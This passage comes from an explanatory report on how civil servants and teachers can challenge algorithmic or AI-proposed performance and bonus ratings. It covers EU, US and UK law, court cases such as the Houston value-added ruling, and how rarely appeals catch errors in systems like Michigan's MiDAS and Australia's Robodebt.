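If a supplier put a high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only after a significant change to its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The market date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a ministry could buy an unchanged product in 2029 and still have until August 2030. A ministry already using such a system could complete its ratings for 2027, 2028 and 2029 before its staff could use Article 86. Products built on language models may lose this grace period sooner because suppliers often replace the underlying model, but the amendments do not specify whether a replacement counts as a significant change.

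The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, was published that month and that the rest were still in development.

### Platform workers have stronger rights

The Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, is an example of a law that regulates decisions rather than products. It covers people who work through digital labour platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers, and member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026.

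A platform must give written reasons when an automated system takes or supports certain serious decisions, including refusing to pay for work and changing the essential terms of the contract. It must give them by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a written reply within two weeks that is specific enough to address the complaint. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

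The phrase "takes or supports" means that an employer cannot avoid the rules by having a manager approve the software's proposal. The directive also lets a courier whose app withholds a payment demand an answer within two weeks. Ordinary civil servants are outside the directive because a ministry does not organise work for customers through a platform, so a tax official rated by a similar model has no such deadline under EU AI law.

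In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management, the use of software to monitor, evaluate or direct workers. Its recommendations would extend protection beyond platform work and leave decisions on dismissal and pay changes to humans. The Commission does not have to follow such a request, but must explain a refusal. It included algorithmic management in its consultation of unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act, planned for the end of 2026.

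Even if the Commission proposed a new directive promptly, it would take effect around 2031 at the pace of the Platform Work Directive, which the Commission proposed in December 2021, five years before the deadline for national laws. The EU treaties also exclude pay itself from the EU's main power to make employment law, so a directive could probably regulate how an employer reaches a pay decision, but not how much money a rating is worth.

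### How the United States and the United Kingdom differ

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Agencies follow a 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, which requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for an agency's action. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment and monitoring for adverse effects. AI used in employment decisions is presumed to be high-impact, but an agency may conclude that a particular tool is not.

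In August 2026 OPM, the US government's personnel office, encouraged agencies to conclude that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasons that when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the decision has its own justification. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, objected that a tool can heavily influence an outcome and still escape the safeguards.

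The memo concerns hiring, but the same test would apply to AI that proposed performance ratings. A careful manager could therefore remove such a system from the high-impact category in the US, while the EU would still treat it as high-risk because it profiles staff. OPM's standard is demanding if agencies take it literally, because a manager can evaluate the logic of a published formula but probably not that of a language model that returns 62 out of 100. But each agency judges whether its own managers meet the standard, which weakens it.

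The United Kingdom regulates the decision, as the GDPR does, and has no high-risk category for staff evaluation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, the rights to contest a decision and obtain human intervention apply only to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". In judging whether involvement was meaningful, an employer must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can define the term by regulation. If a manager gave real thought to a model's proposed rating, those rights do not apply, and the Act has no equivalent of Article 86 of the EU AI Act that would let the employee find out how much the model contributed.

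## Can a civil servant take a pay score to court?

An employer's explanation can show an official what went wrong, but someone outside the ministry, such as a court, may have to order the correction. Before examining a score, courts usually ask whether the official had any right to the money, and governments tend to write bonus rules that give officials no such right.

### Is a bonus a right?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair hearing before an independent tribunal in disputes over their "civil rights and obligations". The Convention binds 46 countries, including Greece and the United Kingdom. Until 2007 the European Court of Human Rights excluded many officials from this protection. Under a test from 1999, staff who exercised public power, such as police officers, could not rely on the article in most disputes about their jobs.

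*Vilho Eskelinen and Others v. Finland* (2007) replaced that test. Several police officers and an office assistant had lost a pay supplement when the state merged their district with another. They said the police command had promised to make up the loss, and the Finnish authorities and courts took more than seven years to reject their claim. Under the old test, the assistant would have had a right to a fair trial and the officers would not, although they had all lost the same supplement.

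The Court now presumes that Article 6 covers officials. A government can rebut this presumption only if national law expressly bars that post or category of staff from the courts and the bar rests on objective grounds in the state's interest. The government has to show that the dispute itself concerns the use of state power or the special bond of trust between the official and the state, not just that the official exercises public power. The Court said that ordinary disputes over salaries and allowances cannot in principle justify a bar. In later cases it has accepted that a bar may be implicit if national law is clear, but it still requires the bar to be justified. The Finnish applicants won because their case had taken too long.

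A civil servant can therefore take a pay dispute to court if it concerns a right that national law at least arguably gives. Article 6 protects access to a court for such rights but does not create a right to money. In *Masson and Van Zon v. the Netherlands* (1995), two acquitted men sought compensation from the state, and the Court held that Article 6 did not apply because Dutch law left the award to the authorities' discretion.

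Whether an official can sue over pay depends largely on the wording of the scheme. If a statute provides that an official rated "good" moves up one step on the pay scale, the official has a right to that step and can sue for it. If it provides only that the official may receive up to a certain sum, budget permitting, there is no specific sum to sue for. Injazati's bonus ceilings work this second way, and the UAE is not a party to the Convention anyway.

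National law can still protect an official who has no right to a bonus. In German administrative courts, an official cannot demand a performance bonus but can demand that the authority decide on it without legal error, using correct facts and proper criteria. English judges have gone further with private employers. In *Clark v Nomura International* (2000), a bank had paid a successful trader no bonus under a discretionary scheme. The High Court held that no reasonable employer would have done so and awarded him £1.35 million. A civil servant in a small bonus scheme could make the same argument, but the result would rarely be so plainly unreasonable.

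### How closely do judges look at an appraisal?

Judges in most countries treat an appraisal as a judgement that the law entrusts to the employer. They ask whether the employer reached it lawfully, not whether they would have given the same rating. EU judges look for a "manifest error of assessment", one so plain that they can identify it without redoing the appraisal. In English public law the question is whether any reasonable authority could have reached the decision. Suppose the head of employee relations from the Injazati example could bring the dispute to a court of this kind:

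| Complaint | How closely a judge would look |
|---|---|
| The recorded satisfaction gain should be 8%, not 5% | Closely, because this is a question of fact |
| The Calibration Committee skipped a step that the rules require | Closely, because this is a question of law |
| The manager marked me down for union work | Closely, but the official may struggle to prove the motive |
| My competency rating should be "proficient", not "partially proficient" | Only for plain unreasonableness |
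| These indicators do not capture what my department does | Hardly at all, because the choice of measure is policy |

Officials therefore have a good case when they challenge a calculation error, but usually a poor one when they challenge a validity error. This is a problem for officials contesting AI scores, because most of the faults researchers have found in scoring models are validity errors.

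Courts should arguably review a rating more closely when a model proposed it. Judges defer to a manager largely because the manager has watched the person work and the law assigns the manager to judge that work. Neither reason applies when the manager adopted a model's number. An official who could prove that the manager did this might persuade a judge to examine the number itself, but proof would depend on records the employer holds.

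### The Tennessee bonus case

American teachers have taken statistical ratings to court. In February 2016 a federal judge, Harry Mattice Jr., rejected claims by two teachers in Knox County, Tennessee, who had missed performance bonuses because of their value-added scores. According to *Teacher-Evaluation Lawsuit in Tennessee Nixed by Federal Judge* (Sawchuk, 2016), one of them, Mark Taylor, was rated highly in classroom observations. His value-added score counted for 35% of his evaluation but was based on only one of his five classes, because pupils in the other four, which were advanced, did not take the state test.

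The teachers relied on the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Mattice held that they had no property interest in a bonus, so this protection did not apply. He also held that the scheme was rational despite its flaws. He reasoned that a state may judge people on part of their work, since classroom observers also see only part of it.

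The teachers had also objected that the state accepted scores at a 68% confidence level, well below the 95% usual in research. Mattice replied that a civil court decides cases on a 51% likelihood, so 68% must be good enough. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a civil judge weighs all the evidence in a case to decide whether a claim is more likely true than false. A 68% confidence level means that a range calculated this way will miss the true value about one time in three, and it does not reflect other evidence about the teacher, such as Taylor's observations.

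### The New York rating case

Sheri Lederman, who taught fourth grade on Long Island, did better in a state court. New York gave teachers a growth score out of 20 based on their pupils' test results. Hers fell from 14 one year to 1 the next, although her pupils did about equally well in both years and much better than the state average. She was still rated effective overall.

In *Lederman v. King* (2016), Judge Roger McDonough set Lederman's score aside as arbitrary and capricious. He relied on evidence that the model was biased against teachers with very high- or low-achieving pupils. High-achieving pupils had little room to show growth, and Lederman's class was small. Nobody had explained why her score fell from 14 to 1. He also objected to the forced distribution of teachers, which put fixed percentages into four categories whether or not pupils across the state had improved.

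Lederman is a rare example of a public employee who won on a validity error. New York law lets people challenge an arbitrary administrative decision without first proving a property right, so she did not face the requirement that stopped the Tennessee teachers. But McDonough ruled only on her score, not on the system as a whole, and the state had already suspended the use of such scores in evaluations. An official bringing a similar challenge would need expert witnesses and system-wide data on pupils or cases to contest one year's rating.

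### The secret model in Houston

The fullest judgment on an algorithmic rating of public employees is the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) by Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas. Nine teachers and a union with more than 6,100 members had sued the Houston school district in 2014.

From 2011 the district rated teachers on their teaching practice, their professional conduct and their pupils' progress. Progress counted for half of the total from 2012 to 2014 and for 30% in 2014–15. The district measured it where it could with EVAAS, a value-added model that it licensed from the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in a teacher's pupils' test scores with the state average. SAS then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of its likely random variation, and sorted the answer into five ratings:

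| Result | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to 2 | Above |
| −1 to 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

Teachers can easily cross these boundaries by chance. If random errors follow a bell curve, about 16% of exactly average teachers will receive one of the two lowest ratings each year, and about 2% will receive the lowest.

In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract. It set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective, and it judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal. But only 20% to 25% of those teachers left each year from 2011 to 2014.

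No one in Houston could check the scores. SAS treated its code and methods as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district. The district did not audit the results or hire anyone to do so, and it admitted that teachers could not reproduce their scores. The teachers' expert tried and failed to reproduce them, even with much more access to the code than a teacher would have.

The district could also leave an error uncorrected after finding it. A district information sheet explained that it would not recalculate one teacher's score because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. Smith found the cost argument troubling but was more concerned by the system's "house-of-cards fragility". Because each score depended on all the others, a teacher could not verify one without the data behind them all.

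Smith's main precedent was *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine samples, which were later destroyed. An appeals court held that the controllers should have been able to test the samples themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's general methods was not enough. Houston had likewise given its teachers a general account of the model and a list of their pupils. Smith thought the teachers' case was in one respect stronger, because laboratories can retest a urine sample, while experts still disagreed on whether a model could measure a teacher's effectiveness.

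The district raised three defences. First, it said the teachers had no right to SAS's trade secrets. Smith agreed, but held that the secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. The remedy was to drop the policy without disclosing the secrets. Second, the district said nobody needs to reproduce a score to the last decimal, but a hundredth of a point could move a teacher into a different rating. Third, it said the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith wrote that, given the district's published goals, it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely disregard the score.

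Only one of the four claims survived the district's attempt to end the case before trial:

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers could not check the calculation (procedural due process) | Could go to trial | They had no meaningful way to find errors that might cost them their jobs |
| Scores had no rational link to good teaching (substantive due process) | Rejected | A government may use a blunt tool that works only slightly |
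| The system was too vague to tell teachers what to do | Rejected | Teachers knew that a low score could lead to dismissal |
| Supervisors had to align their own ratings with the scores (equal protection) | Rejected | Alignment did not sort teachers into classes, and the scores passed the test of rationality |

Smith used "accurate" to mean only that a score had no calculation errors. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the score measured good teaching. The constitutional standard of rationality is very easy for a government to meet. A judge in another Tennessee case said that rating a teacher by the test results of pupils in Arizona or by the local baseball team's season, for example, would fail it. One of the Houston teachers' experts also conceded that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

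The rejected alignment claim also matters for AI scoring. The district denied having a policy of aligning supervisors' observations with the model's scores, and Smith found the evidence disputed. If supervisors did adjust their observations to match the model, those observations were no longer an independent check on it, but there was no constitutional remedy.

The case never reached trial. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district agreed in October 2017 to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for dismissal. The district had ended its contract with SAS the year before. Loewus's account of the settlement does not mention bonuses. Smith's opinion came from a trial-level court, so other American judges may adopt or ignore its reasoning.

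A state court in New Mexico instead put the burden of proof on the employer, suspending all consequences of teachers' value-added scores until the state could show that the system was reliable, valid and fair. Two years later the state had still not presented its evidence at trial, according to *New Mexico’s Motion for Summary Judgment, Following Houston’s Precedent-Setting Ruling* by Amrein-Beardsley, who had testified as an expert in the Houston case.

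### Why a job counted and a bonus did not

Under the Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Board of Regents v. Roth*, a benefit is property only if a person has a legitimate claim of entitlement to it under some law, contract or settled understanding, not just a hope or expectation of receiving it. Hundreds of Houston teachers had continuing contracts, which the district could end only for good cause, and the rest had a claim to their jobs until their contracts ended. The Knox County teachers had no comparable claim to a bonus.

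Houston argued that it had not taken anyone's job. The union had identified twelve members whose contracts the district had moved to end over low scores, but all had resigned, retired or accepted reassignment before formal proceedings. Smith answered that the teachers wanted an order to stop the practice, not damages, and that a realistic threat was enough for that.

Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh factors such as the risk of error to decide how much procedure is due, but only once they find a property interest. If Houston had used the same secret, unaudited scores only to award bonuses, then under the Knox County reasoning its teachers would have had no constitutional right to check them. Italian judges took the opposite approach in the case of teachers whom an algorithm had posted far from home, treating the inability to understand the software as a defect in itself.

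A legislature can let employees contest a pay decision by making the payment an entitlement. Most US federal employees on the General Schedule, the main pay scale, move up a step at fixed intervals if their work is acceptable. By law, an employee who is denied a step can ask the agency to reconsider and then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which is outside the agency. The law gives no such appeal to an employee whose rating was high enough for the step but too low for a bonus.

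### Who hears a federal employee's appeal?

Until this summer, a unionised federal employee who disputed a rating could often file a grievance under the union's contract, and the dispute could end up before an outside arbitrator. New appraisal rules from OPM, in force since 6 August 2026, end that option. *Collective Bargaining Guidance Concerning the Final Rule on Performance Appraisal* (Kupor, 2026), a July memo from OPM's director, explains that contracts already allowing such grievances protect staff until they expire, and that one that rolls over without renegotiation counts as new. When a contract ends, agencies should tell arbitrators that they no longer have authority over pending cases about ratings. Employees may keep two options, an informal request for reconsideration and, where the agency allows it, an internal grievance. Both leave the decision with the employer, as Injazati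 does for most staff.

The same rules ended the mandatory second review of the lowest rating and allowed forced distribution, which OPM's regulations had prohibited for decades. OPM then capped high ratings at 40%, calling the cap "a ceiling, not a target", and said that a smaller group of high performers should mean larger bonuses (Federal News Network, *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees*, 2026). A rating near the cut-off is now worth more money and is harder to challenge.

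On 31 July OPM also finalised rules under which it replaces the MSPB as the judge of appeals over layoffs, dismissals during probation, and "suitability" actions, in which the government finds someone unfit for federal employment.

| | Before, at the MSPB | Now, at OPM |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An administrative judge, then a three-member board | OPM staff, whose decisions the director may reopen |
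| How | Hearing with witnesses and cross-examination | On paper, with a hearing only for some factual disputes |
| Court review | Federal appeals court | None |

None of these appeals is about pay, but a pay rating can now affect them. Government Executive's *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* reports that a fourth rule makes recent performance count for more than length of service in layoffs, which the government calls "reductions in force" (RIFs). So an official who accepts a wrong rating because the lost bonus is small could later lose their job over it.

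By the time of a layoff, it may be too late to correct a rating. According to OPM's *Reduction in Force Appeals Frequently Asked Questions*, the employee must prove that the agency broke the layoff rules and that this changed the outcome. The agency must hand over its record of the case, but the employee cannot demand other documents. Someone whose only complaint is an inaccurate old rating would probably fail, because the agency applied the rules correctly to the rating on file. Such an employee might have the kind of property interest that helped the Houston teachers, but would first have to persuade a court to hear the claim.

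OPM argues that the change would speed up appeals. It aims to decide layoff appeals within 120 days and the others within 60, and reports that the MSPB resolved only 55.8% of its cases within 120 days in the 2025 financial year (OPM, 2026). It also says that its adjudicators have no contact with the officials whose decisions they review. However, Government Executive notes that much of the MSPB's backlog arose because it had too few members to decide cases after President Trump dismissed one of them in February 2025.

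The legal dispute is over what Congress intended in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. OPM argues that its own regulations, not the act, gave layoff appeals to the MSPB. It can point out that Congress could have listed layoffs in the act but did not. Raymond Limon, a former MSPB member, told Government Executive that the act split one agency in two so that the office setting personnel policy would not also judge appeals. His argument applies especially to layoffs based on ratings, because OPM also sets the limit on high ratings.

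Four unions, including AFGE, the largest federal union, sued OPM in a federal court in San Francisco on 24 August. They challenge the appraisal rules and a separate rule on suitability, but not the rules that move appeals to OPM. In AFGE's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the unions argue that forced distribution violates a law requiring appraisals to be as accurate as feasible and to use objective criteria, because a quota makes a rating depend on colleagues instead. OPM responds that ratings are inflated and that it intends to limit only the two highest levels.

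The unions have a more specific argument about grievances. The law requires union contracts to include a grievance procedure, defines a grievance as any complaint about a matter relating to employment, and lets the two sides agree to exclude subjects. It does not mention exclusion by regulation. Kupor's memo relies on a different provision, under which agencies need not bargain over proposals that conflict with a government-wide regulation. The court will have to decide whether that provision lets OPM use a regulation to remove a subject that the law otherwise leaves to bargaining. If the unions win, they can again negotiate for outside arbitrators to hear disputes over ratings. If they lose, a federal employee whose union contract has expired will have to take a disputed rating to the agency that issued it.

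## Do appeals catch the mistakes?

Officials who cannot go to court have to rely on whatever appeal their employer offers. The catch rate is the share of all wrong decisions that appeals correct. It is a better measure of how well an appeal system protects staff than the reversal rate people tend to use, which is the share of appeals that succeed. The two rates can differ widely because many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal.

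The catch rate for errors against staff is the chance that a wrongly scored person appeals, multiplied by the chance that the appeal corrects the score. Suppose a government gives 1,000 officials the wrong rating, half of them too low and half too high. If 12% of the 500 underrated officials appeal and 80% of those win, 60 people appeal and 48 get a new rating, which corrects 9.6% of the errors against staff. The 500 overrated officials have no motive to appeal, so appeals correct only 4.8% of all the errors, even though 80% of appeals succeed.

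Now suppose the government makes appealing much easier. Of the underrated officials, 300 appeal and 240 win, but 500 correctly rated colleagues also appeal and lose. The reversal rate falls from 80% to 30%, yet appeals now correct 48% of the errors against staff, up from 9.6%. It is therefore hard to judge an appeal system by its reversal rate unless someone also rechecks the decisions that nobody appealed, which employers and agencies rarely do.

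### The missing suffix in Washington, D.C.

Just before Christmas 2013, the public school system in Washington, D.C., told its teachers' union that 44 teachers had received wrong ratings for the 2012–13 school year. A value-added score made up 35% of these teachers' evaluations. Mathematica Policy Research, a private firm, calculated the scores.

The cause was a suffix missing from one of thousands of lines of code, according to a Politico report that the blog The Principal reposted. Barbara Devaney, Mathematica's chief operating officer, called it "a very small typo" that entered the code during an upgrade that year. Isenberg and Walsh list nine changes to the model in that upgrade. Before the release, the firm held 40 hours of meetings to review the new version and paid independent programmers to read the code line by line. Nobody noticed the typo until another routine quality review in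 November, after the school system had used the scores to pay bonuses and dismiss staff.

*D.C. Schools Disclose Errors in Teacher Evaluations; Union Wants Answers* (Ujifusa, 2013) reported that half of the 44 wrong ratings were too low and half were too high. The errors affected 10% of the 440 teachers with value-added scores, the only teachers they could have affected, though the school system stressed that this was about 1% of its 4,000 teachers. One teacher lost their job over an "ineffective" rating that should have been "minimally effective". Three others each missed a $15,000 bonus because they were rated "effective" instead of "highly effective".

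The school system offered the dismissed teacher a job with back pay from the start of the school year, and promised the three bonuses immediately. Jason Kamras, the official in charge of personnel, wrote to the union that overrated teachers would be "held harmless" and would not hear about the recalculation (HuffPost's *Minor Glitch Leads To Major Criticism Of Michelle Rhee's Signature Initiative* prints the letter). He did not know whether any of them had received a bonus by mistake, but said the school system would not ask for the money back.

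This remedy was generous and probably sensible, since the overrated teachers had done nothing wrong. It would be harder to copy under a quota, where an inflated score can take a place from a colleague. Because the school system did not tell the people affected about the corrections, its account was harder to check. The union asked for a list of everyone affected and an explanation of how the error was discovered.

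None of the published accounts credits an appeal with finding the fault, and it is hard to see how one could have. An appeal panel would have found each teacher's records in order, and Mathematica described the changes in individual scores as very small. Its review found that some scores had been too high and others too low.

The same letter announced another correction. The school system had given observations by school administrators a weight of 60% and those by visiting "master educators" 40%. Several employees and the school system's own lawyers pointed out that it had never communicated this policy clearly, a complaint the employees could make without seeing any code. The school system recalculated the observation scores with equal weights and raised those that had been lower under the old policy.

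Employees who suspect an error in their score may not have the evidence to prove it. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher in the same school system, had excellent observation ratings but lost her job after a low value-added score. More than half her pupils had come from another primary school, and some D.C. teachers were at risk of receiving pupils whose earlier scores were falsely high, according to Education Week (2012). Such pupils would seem to have learned little under their new teacher. To prove that this had lowered her score, Wysocki would have had to show that the other school's test results were wrong.

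Defenders of the D.C. system argued that dropping the statistical model would make errors harder to catch. NCTQ's *The value-add of value-add* argues that this would replace one black box with another, the one "inside principals' heads". NCTQ, the National Council on Teacher Quality, is an advocacy group that supports such evaluations, but it has a point about bugs. Mathematica could rerun its code and find every teacher the typo had affected, which is impossible with a principal's judgement from last spring. Only whoever holds the code can run such a check, so it helps staff only if the holder looks for errors. In 2015, Chicago's school system had an error in its teacher ratings, caused by code that its own accountability office had written. The office said it had fixed the error and that very few teachers had changed category, but a news report reposted by Big Education Ape (2015) left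 some doubt about whether it had corrected everything.

### Four larger systems

Governments and insurers have published more about appeals against other decisions, namely exam grades, fraud accusations, demands to repay benefits and refusals of medical treatment.

| System | Wrong decisions | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan unemployment fraud findings, 2013–15 | 69% of those nobody appealed | About 7% | Up to 92% | Judges' rulings, then an audit, lawsuits and press reports |
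| Australia's Robodebt, 2015–19 | All debts based only on averaged income | Unknown, but a tribunal heard fewer than 0.1% | Unknown | Tribunal rulings, then court cases |
| Medicare Advantage refusals, 2024 | Unknown | 11.5% | 80.7%, in full or in part | Insurers must report totals, but nobody checks refusals without an appeal systematically |
| School exams in England | Depends on the subject | About 5% of grades | About a fifth | Exam boards test examiners with scripts that already have agreed marks |

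These figures are only a rough guide to appeals over pay scores. People who lose their income or medical treatment have a stronger reason to appeal than officials who lose part of a bonus, so officials may appeal less often. But officials know their employer's rules better than claimants know the benefit rules, and many have a union to help them.

### Michigan rechecked what nobody had appealed

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect unemployment benefit fraud. In many cases it issued fraud findings with no person involved. The penalties could reach four times the amount in dispute.

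Unusually, Michigan later reviewed the fraud findings that people had not appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 of them. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator. In total, the agency reversed 43,928 findings, or 69%, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the better-known error rate of 93%, which came from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

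People had appealed another 4,955 findings, about 7% of the total. When the state's auditor examined the system in 2016, judges had upheld the agency in only 8% of fraud appeals and had reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). If appeals corrected the full 92%, they fixed about 4,560 findings. The review later found another 43,928 wrong findings, so appeals caught at most 9.4% of the roughly 48,490 total.

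That estimate needs two qualifications. In most of the later reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud, so the fraud accusation was wrong even where they did owe the money. The estimate also leaves out any fraud that MiDAS failed to flag, which nobody would have appealed.

Many people did not appeal because they did not learn in time that they had been accused. The Associated Press (2017) reported on a class action alleging that the software sent questions to online accounts whose owners never saw them. The state auditor found that the agency had not given proper notice in 2014, so the people it accused could not appeal before the deadline, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Those who did appeal joined a queue that reached more than 26,000 cases of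 all kinds in April 2015. An employer therefore cannot assume that staff who do not appeal accept their ratings.

### Robodebt and the appeals that changed nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated benefit recipients' earnings by spreading their yearly income from tax records evenly over the year. Someone who worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six therefore appeared to have been earning while claiming, and received a demand for repayment. Michigan made a similar mistake with quarterly wages. In an interim count, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) linked 72% of its reversals in one group of cases to averaging.

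The Australian government raised about 470,000 debts against about 373,000 people, and in May 2020 it promised to refund more than 720 million Australian dollars (The New Daily, 2020). Very few of these debts came before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the independent body that reviewed such decisions. Terry Carney, a law professor who ruled against the scheme as a member of that tribunal, put the share at 0.05%, according to the University of Sydney (2023). A government minister, citing the later public inquiry, gave a higher count of 424 cases in which the tribunal found the averaging used to calculate the debts wrong, or about 0.09% of all the debts (Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Neither figure includes debts that the department reduced after people complained to it directly.

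The scheme drew heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, when the government was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. A class action followed, and in 2020 the government cancelled every debt based on averaging. SBS reported that a later settlement added 548.5 million dollars, most of it compensation.

Appealing could even leave people worse off. Andrew Wilkie (2020), an independent member of the Australian parliament, described two constituents who could not share in the 2020 settlement because they had already appealed and lost. He considered their appeals as flawed as the original decisions. An official who loses a grievance because nobody has found the bug behind it should still benefit when the bug is found and corrected. The D.C. school system avoided this problem by recalculating everyone's scores, whether or not they had complained.

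### A reversal rate of 80% and an unknown catch rate

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans for people who qualify for Medicare, the US federal insurance mainly for those aged 65 and over. Patients often need the insurer's approval before treatment, and insurers increasingly use software, including AI, to handle the requests. In 2024 insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF.

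Appeals therefore changed about 9.3% of all refusals. The share of mistakes they caught could be quite different, because nobody knows how many of the other refusals were wrong. If the other refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, appeals caught 11.5% of the mistakes. If only one in ten of the others was wrong, appeals caught about half. KFF also points out that an overturned refusal is not always a mistake, since the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal.

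The newest figures, for 2025, come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which puts the reversal rate for Medicare Advantage at 67%. This does not show that appeals have become less successful since 2024, because the new figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers. Insurers must publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. Civil servants would face the same problem if their government published only the reversal rate for their grievances.

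### Exam marks in England

In England, schools can ask an exam board to review the marking of GCSEs and A-levels, the main exams at 16 and 18. In recent summers they have challenged roughly one grade in twenty, and about a fifth of those, or about 1% of all grades, have changed. Schools can usually see the marked script before deciding whether to challenge a grade, while most employees who are scored can see less of the evidence behind their scores.

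Whether 1% is low depends on what counts as a mistake. In 2018 the exam regulator, Ofqual, estimated the probability that a pupil received the grade a senior examiner's marks would have given them. It ranged from 96% for one maths qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. Reviews correct little of this disagreement by design, because since 2016 reviewers in England may change a mark only if it contains an error, not because they would have chosen a different but equally reasonable one.

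A ministry's grievance committee would probably correct a mistyped figure in a rating, whether a manager or a language model produced it, but leave a score that another reasonable rater would have put eight points higher. The committee's reversal rate could be low even if its members did their job well, because most of the variation in scores would be outside their remit.

Exam boards also find errors without relying on complaints. During online marking, they mix in scripts for which senior examiners have already agreed a mark, and they stop or retrain examiners whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones. Ofqual's estimates drew on data from these checks, which catch generous marking as readily as harsh marking. Ministries could test a scoring model on reports that a panel has already rated, although few offices have the thousands of similar documents that keep the cost low for exam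 boards.

### How often do staff appeal their appraisals?

Published counts of appeals against civil servants' appraisals are scarce, and Injazati has produced none yet. The D.C. schools granted four of the 14 appeals they received in 2011, according to The Washington Times (2011). The school system had agreed to let administrators speak up for older teachers with poor results, so some of the four may have been granted out of leniency, not because the score was wrong. Even if all four corrected errors, the figure doesn't show what share of mistakes appeals catch, because nobody rechecked the ratings of teachers who did not appeal.

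A single office might see very few appeals. As a rough example, suppose a ministry of 200 people had the D.C. error rate of 10%, with half of the 20 wrong ratings too high and half too low. If 12% of the ten underrated officials appealed and 80% of those won, the ministry would correct about one rating a year and leave 19 wrong.

The share who appeal could easily be lower than 12%. In the Injazati example, a wrong entry cost the head of employee relations up to AED 13,300, but an official who does not know about the entry has to guess whether there is an error. If the official thinks there is a one in ten chance of an error and is sure to win if there is one, the expected gain is at most AED 1,330. To appeal, the official has to build a case within five working days and accuse a manager who will rate them again next year. Many people would reasonably let it go, even though someone who knew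 about the error would have good reason to complain. The European courts' tests call for notice with full figures, which would raise the catch rate mainly by making wrongly scored people more likely to appeal.

Some appellants are in a stronger position. The school district of Arlington, Texas, appealed to the state education agency because it thought scores on certain writing tests were too low. The letter grades of the six schools whose ratings it appealed rose, and another 38 schools improved by less than a full grade, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*. A school district can compare results across dozens of schools and employs people who understand them. A union that could see everyone's scores would be in a similar position, and a successful appeal could correct the ratings of members who hadn't noticed a mistake.

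### Do appeals make employers more careful?

Appeals can be useful even when they catch few of the mistakes, because managers who know that someone may check their decisions have a reason to take more care. If that care prevents errors, the catch rate understates the benefit of appeals.

The Medicare figures offer some support. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. This doesn't happen in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, or in the private plans sold through the Affordable Care Act marketplace. In 2025, insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplace. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage plans consider appeals more carefully. Medicare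 Advantage plans also refused a smaller share of requests, 12% compared with 14% in Medicaid managed care and 18% in the marketplace. But the three programmes cover different patients and treatments, so the comparison cannot show that outside review caused either difference.

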